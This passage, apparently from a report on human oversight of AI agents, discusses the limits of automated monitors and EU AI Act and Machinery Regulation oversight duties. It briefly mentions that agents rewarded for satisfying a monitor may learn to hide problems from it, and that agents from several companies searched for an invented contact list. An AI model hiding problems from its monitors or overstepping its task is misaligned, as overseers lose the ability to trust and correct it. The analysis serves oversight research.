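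There are good reasons not to go further than that. The classifier did worse on real incidents than on planted commands, and all of these figures come from the company that built it. A monitor may also share blind spots with the agent it watches, especially if both use similar models. Two monitors that each miss 11% of commands would together miss 1.2% if their errors were independent, but 6.1% with a dependence of 0.5 in the formula used earlier for repeated human errors. Using models from different companies should help, but the agents that searched for the invented contact list came from more than one company.

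Monitors can also create a training problem similar to the one with careless approvals. If developers reward an agent for satisfying its monitor, it may learn to hide problems from the monitor instead of avoiding them. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping monitors' scores out of training for this reason. Someone also has to oversee the monitor. That person will see even fewer failures than the reviewers did and, if the monitor is very reliable, will be in the same position as an operator beside a very reliable machine.

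Mitchell and colleagues want machine checks to supplement human review, mainly for properties that need no judgement. They also mention "guardian agents", which could watch for signs that a user's attention is slipping and alert the user.

The case for replacing people with an automated monitor is strongest for routine permission requests, which people handle badly and find tedious. It is much weaker for decisions about what an organisation should want, such as whether to accept a legal risk, because there may be no right answer for the monitor to check against. People should also test the monitor regularly with known errors, which is a better use of their time than approving thousands of harmless commands.

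### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. Suppliers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

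Making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, given the evidence that training and instructions don't prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the Act's awareness duty hard to enforce. It also criticises the Act for concentrating on suppliers and so failing to adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

Organisations that use high-risk AI systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Before employers start using such a system, they must tell affected workers and their representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

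None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The amendment also softened a general duty on staff knowledge of AI, so companies must now take measures to support that knowledge but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

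The same amendment also affects factories by moving machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's main requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 14 but not necessarily Article 26, so the duty to assign competent, trained overseers may not carry over. A camera that only sorts parts by appearance would probably fall outside the high-risk rules because, under the amendment, quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety function.

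The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, an article from the testing company Intertek. In some respects the regulation fits the evidence on human attention better than the AI Act does. Manufacturers must reduce operators' fatigue and stress, partly by avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Machines that change their own behaviour must stay within a defined task and space. An emergency stop must be a backup to other safeguards, not a replacement for them. Autonomous mobile machines must alert their supervisor to danger but also perform their safety functions without the supervisor's help.

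None of these provisions requires anyone to measure how well people oversee a system over time. Article 72 of the AI Act comes closest. It requires suppliers to monitor whether their high-risk systems continue to meet the Act's requirements, which include effective human oversight, but not to test the overseers. Guidance on these monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027 and could recommend such tests.

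The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* proposes that rules should require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the system, instead of just requiring a reviewer to be present. That would be an improvement, but a company could comply with a single test at launch, when its reviewers are at their best. To detect a decline, the rules would have to require repeated tests during ordinary work.
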